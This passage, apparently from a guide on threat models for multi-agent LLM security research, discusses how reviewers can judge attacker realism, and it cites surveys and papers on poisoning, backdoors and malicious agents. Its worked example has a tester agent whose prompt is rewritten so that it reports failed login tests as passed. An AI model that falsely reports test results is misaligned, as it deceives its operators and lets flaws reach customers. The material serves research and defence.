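The owner of the coding team can estimate the threat from its own permissions and logs. Researchers who publish an attack usually have no particular company in mind, but they still have to convince peer reviewers, the researchers who advise a conference or journal on which papers to accept, that some operator could face it. If one operator controls every model in their experiment, they need to answer the critics' objection.

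### Questions a reviewer can ask

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) advise designers to consider who might want to abuse a system, how they could do it and how much risk results. Their advice draws on full-access tests of deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. For a published attack, Eykholt and colleagues suggest asking what the attacker needs before starting, whether having it would point to a bigger security failure elsewhere in the system, and whether ordinary security already deals with that failure.

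For a paper about a single-operator team, a reviewer can turn this advice into four questions.

1. Who is the attacker? "A malicious agent" doesn't answer this, because the agent is only the means. A stranger, a model's publisher and an employee know different things about the team.
2. How did the attacker get access? Eykholt and colleagues complain that researchers tend to skip to the stage at which the attacker exploits the model. An experiment that begins with a rewritten profile skips the same steps.
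3. Why would the attacker not do something easier? Evtimov and colleagues want threat models to weigh what an attacker gains against what the attack costs. In their experience, unsophisticated attacks were more probable than elaborate ones and just as hard to defend against.
4. Who would use the defence? Somebody has to be in a position to install it, and to lack a cheaper way of stopping the same attacker.

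These criteria come from published critiques, and reviewers may apply different ones in practice. Some conferences post their reviews and the authors' replies on the website OpenReview. Three searches for reviews of multi-agent security papers returned no pages from that site, though such reviews may well exist. It is therefore still unclear how often reviewers raise the single-operator objection and how authors respond.

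### From "malicious" to "faulty"

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) retitled one of the best-known papers on the subject before publication. An early version was still called *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents* on 30 September 2024. They warned in that version's abstract that malicious users might introduce malicious agents when people deploy agents separately. The version in the ICML 2025 proceedings is titled *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, and its abstract refers to "clumsy or even malicious agents". One of their conference slides still has the heading "Introducing Malicious Agents". No source gives a reason for the new title, so the change isn't evidence that reviewers objected to the first one.

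The new title fits a single-operator team better, because an agent can be faulty without an attacker. But Huang and colleagues designed AutoTransform to plant errors that are hard to spot. Ordinary mistakes aren't selected for stealth, so the results may overstate the damage from ordinary faults. A reviewer who accepts the word "faulty" should ask whether the planted errors resemble the ones agents make on their own.

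### What companies expose to outsiders

The dispute over which attackers are realistic is older than language-model agents. Much of it concerned adversarial examples, inputs such as photographs that an attacker alters slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Evtimov and colleagues describe a 2018 critique by Gilmer and others, who examined the scenarios researchers used to justify this work. They found that most scenarios didn't match the setting the researchers then studied, and that no realistic scenario required the alterations to be imperceptible. A paper has the same mismatch if it uses agents from rival firms as its motivation but tests a team with one owner.

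Evidence from working systems supports this. Apruzzese and others looked for adversarial examples among the inputs to a deployed detector of phishing web pages. According to Eykholt and colleagues' summary, they found small traces of such inputs, but none came from a published attack method. The phishers had used simple tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling. Eykholt and colleagues also cite a 2018 case in which two fraudsters used a deepfake app to make lifelike images from photographs and fed them to a Chinese facial recognition system through a modified phone. The fraudsters used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices and needed no knowledge of the model's internals.

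In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry to see how far research assumptions match practice more generally. Between April and July 2023, participants anonymously answered 43 questions, many about who could access their models and data. The researchers then compared the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack, using existing surveys of the research literature. The table gives some of the comparisons.

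| Attack | Common assumption in research | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, which lowers a model's accuracy through its training data | 13 of 16 papers altered 10–30% of the training data | at most about 11% took that share of their data from public sources |
| Backdoors planted through training data | 20 of 32 papers altered 10–30% of the training data | 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs |
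| Adversarial examples made with full knowledge of the model | the attacker has the weights and can submit inputs | 4.1% allowed outsiders both |
| Adversarial examples made by querying the model | 8 of 11 papers needed 100–1,000 queries | 4.8% allowed that many |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks are possible in practice but that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. For example, companies tended towards extremes in how many queries they allowed. More than a third of participants allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit.

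Other answers in the survey weaken the critics' position. Although 71.6% of participants said outsiders couldn't access their training data, 10% of that group had taken more than three-quarters of the data from public sources, where a stranger might have tampered with it. And 48.1% of all participants fine-tuned models that somebody else had made, a setting that only 12 of the 32 backdoor papers covered. The survey therefore supports critics who doubt that outsiders can get into a company's systems, but it also gives researchers good reason to study the data and models that the company brings in.

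The survey is limited evidence about agents. Its participants came mostly from Europe and North America, and the researchers recruited many of them through social media and personal contacts. The answers are self-reported and date from before companies commonly ran teams of agents. The percentages above also concern outsiders, so they don't measure how many employees could edit a prompt.

### Strict with defences, lenient with attacks

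Much of today's reviewing practice in machine-learning security goes back to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences against adversarial examples that the ICLR conference had just accepted. Seven of them worked by obscuring the gradient, which an attacker uses to find the small change to an input that will most increase the model's error. Using new techniques for approximating the gradient, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

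One of the defeated defences shows the risk of assuming a restricted attacker. It randomly resized and padded each image before the model classified it. Its designers dismissed an attack that accounted for all the possible random choices as "computationally impossible". In their own strongest test, the model kept an accuracy of 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices and reduced its accuracy to zero.

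They concluded that researchers should define a realistic threat model but shouldn't put unrealistic limits on the attacker, two lessons that can seem to conflict. At a minimum, the attacker should know the model's architecture and training method and be able to query it. Researchers also shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing power, because a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes a second. They also pointed out that the burden of proof is uneven, since an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

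Eykholt and colleagues argue that the field now applies this scepticism only to defence papers. In their account, reviewers often suspect that a defence's designers haven't tested it enough, even without evidence of a flaw. The review period is too short to run more tests, so the paper is likely to be rejected. They say reviewers are more lenient with attack papers, and give as an example the attack on a hospital's monitoring system published in 2023 at USENIX, a leading security conference. With a complete record of who had opened which files, the attacker disguised all the covering requests and 77% of the requests for the target file. With only part of the record, the figures fell to 25% and 70%. Even then, the attack's designers assumed that the partial record was accurate.

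One paper can illustrate a double standard but can't show how common it is. Comparing the reviews of accepted and rejected papers would be better evidence. The complaint is still plausible, because the asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues describe makes a successful attack much easier to demonstrate than a sound defence.

The two groups disagree most clearly about whether to limit an attacker's practice attempts. Athalye and colleagues reject a cap of a few thousand attack iterations as artificial, while Eykholt and colleagues compare unlimited attempts to a login page that never locks anyone out. For the coding team, each is right about a different part of the system. Limiting practice on the open-weight model would be unrealistic because anyone can run a private copy. But a stranger has no copy of the company's prompts, tools and message routes, and has to learn about them from a system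 that can log and block suspicious requests. Blocking has some value, since Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try even when they knew every component.

### Attacks on agent teams that assume internal access

Multi-agent security researchers have begun to make similar complaints about their own field. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (2025) promises "feasible and well-justified threat models" for each weakness it covers, with examples from MetaGPT and ChatDev. An, Li and colleagues (2026) are more critical, writing in *ACIArena* that many existing attacks suit only one system or agent role, or depend heavily on detailed internal access, which limits their practical use.

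An and colleagues' own benchmark has 1,356 test cases on six multi-agent systems. The attacks enter through agents' inputs, agents' profiles and messages in transit. The attacker doesn't know the system's internal workflow, which removes part of the problem the researchers identified. But the attacker can still supply a malicious agent or interfere with communication, and the stated goal is to get malicious agents into a decentralised system. An and colleagues therefore don't explain how a profile could become malicious in a team with one owner, even though their introduction mentions the coding tool Cursor, whose planners, workers and reviewers closely resemble the coding team. A stranger could reach only the agents' inputs without breaking into the company.

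Authors can sometimes repair a paper's motivation without changing the experiment much. Yang and colleagues justify *Among Us* with a decentralised setting, but a single operator who downloads specialised models from different publishers could be in a similar position. The selection claim would still apply to the crudest malicious models in the study, because a company that ran ordinary tests before adding a model to its pool might well notice one that had learned to prefer the worst answers. Meeting the objection fully would require a malicious model that passes such tests.

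### Worst-case attackers and their cost

Some researchers admit that their attacker is unrealistic and defend the choice. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, study software that detects intruders on a computer network. They give the attacker full knowledge of the detector and call this "intentionally generous", since outsiders normally can't query such a system, let alone see inside it. They argue that if protection works under these conditions, it should be worth even more under realistic ones.

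The argument is sound if the generous threat model includes every realistic attacker. Let K be the set of attackers that a researcher considers, K′ the set of realistic ones, and L(a) the loss that attacker a can cause despite the defence. Then

if K′ ⊆ K, the largest L(a) in K′ ≤ the largest L(a) in K

The worst case in K is an upper bound on the harm that any realistic attacker can do. The researcher still has to find that worst case, which the designers of the ICLR defences failed to do. K also has to be broad enough. elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 model configurations, but only against three gradient-based attacks, so their results don't cover an intruder who uses another kind of attack.

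The usual experiment gives the attacker complete control of one agent, the tester, but guarantees that the other four are sound. This makes defence easier, since poisoned shared weights could compromise all five. A defence that contains the tester therefore doesn't establish an upper limit on the damage from poisoned shared weights.

The inequality also doesn't support claims that an attack is practical, because an attacker who can rewrite profiles may succeed where the author of a web page would fail. Generous assumptions about the attacker therefore make a successful attack less convincing, although they strengthen the evidence for a defence that holds.

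A better reason to publish attacks with no known victim is that systems change faster than evidence about them accumulates. Grosse and colleagues call their survey a snapshot and advise against basing security assessments on settings a company could change. A reviewer in 2024 who insisted on a documented case of hundreds of agents working against their own operator would probably have rejected work that looked far-sighted after July 2026. So a lack of incidents is a weak reason to reject a paper, as long as the paper can describe how the first incident might happen.

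The main drawback of worst-case research is that people build defences for the wrong attacker. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing AI security, listed 31 defences against adversarial examples when Eykholt and colleagues checked. Every one either filtered the model's inputs or tried to make the model more robust, and none used the rest of the system, for example to slow down an attacker who was still experimenting. Evtimov and colleagues judged in 2020 that defences of this sort had not substantially improved security in practice, because real deployments violated the defences' assumptions. The same may be happening with agents, since An and colleagues report that defences from simplified test environments often failed on more realistic systems, and that narrow ones could create new weaknesses.

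This drawback arises mainly when a paper moves from measuring harm to giving advice, so it makes sense for reviewers to ask more of papers that make stronger claims.

| What the authors claim | What a reviewer can reasonably ask for |
|---|---|
| A malicious agent in this team would do a certain amount of damage | a realistic team, and the same attack on a single agent for comparison |
| The attack threatens teams with one operator | a named route, the access it requires, and a reason the attacker would not act more directly |
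| Operators should adopt the defence | a named route, attackers who adapt to the defence, its effect on ordinary work, and a comparison with standard security measures |

By this standard, much of the existing work supports the first claim well, but papers overreach when they make the second or third claim in their introduction or conclusion.

### Two motivations for one paper

Suppose some researchers run an experiment on the coding team, with all five agents on one downloaded model. They rewrite the tester's prompt so that it reports failed login tests as passed. As a defence, they add an agent that reruns a sample of the tests and compares the results. They might motivate the paper like this:

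> Companies increasingly rely on teams of language-model agents to write software. Because agents trust one another's messages, a single malicious agent can compromise the whole team. We study a team in which the tester is malicious and propose a checking agent that detects its false reports.

Or they might write this:

> We consider a company that runs five coding agents on one downloaded model. Its product managers can edit the agents' prompts without approval but cannot change the product's code. A product manager, or somebody with a stolen password, tells the testing agent to report failed login tests as passed, so that flaws in the login code reach customers. The attacker can read every prompt but cannot alter the model. In 2025, an xAI employee changed a live chatbot's prompt without asking anyone to confirm it, though we know of no such attack on a team of agents. We measure how many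 flawed changes reach customers. We also compare our checking agent with two simpler measures, a second person's approval for prompt changes and software that reads results directly from the test program.

A critic can dismiss the first version by asking why the company would include a malicious tester. Pointing out that agent teams are popular doesn't answer that question. Neither does pointing out that the agents trust each other, since that explains how damage would spread but not how it would start.

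The second version explains how one agent can turn against the company while four others running on the same weights keep behaving as intended. The attacker has a reason to go through the tester, since a product manager in this company can't edit the code. The paper also acknowledges how limited the evidence is, and it tests its defence against what a sensible company would try first. That comparison might show that the checking agent isn't worth having, which would be useful to know.

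A reviewer could still doubt that many companies let product managers edit prompts so freely. A survey like the one by Grosse and colleagues could help show how common this is.

The attack route has to match the experiment as well as the introduction. If the paper had named a hostile web page instead, the experiment would have needed to send the false information through the researcher agent and hide the tester's prompt from the attacker. If the paper had named a poisoned model, it could not have assumed that the new checking agent was sound unless that agent ran on different weights.
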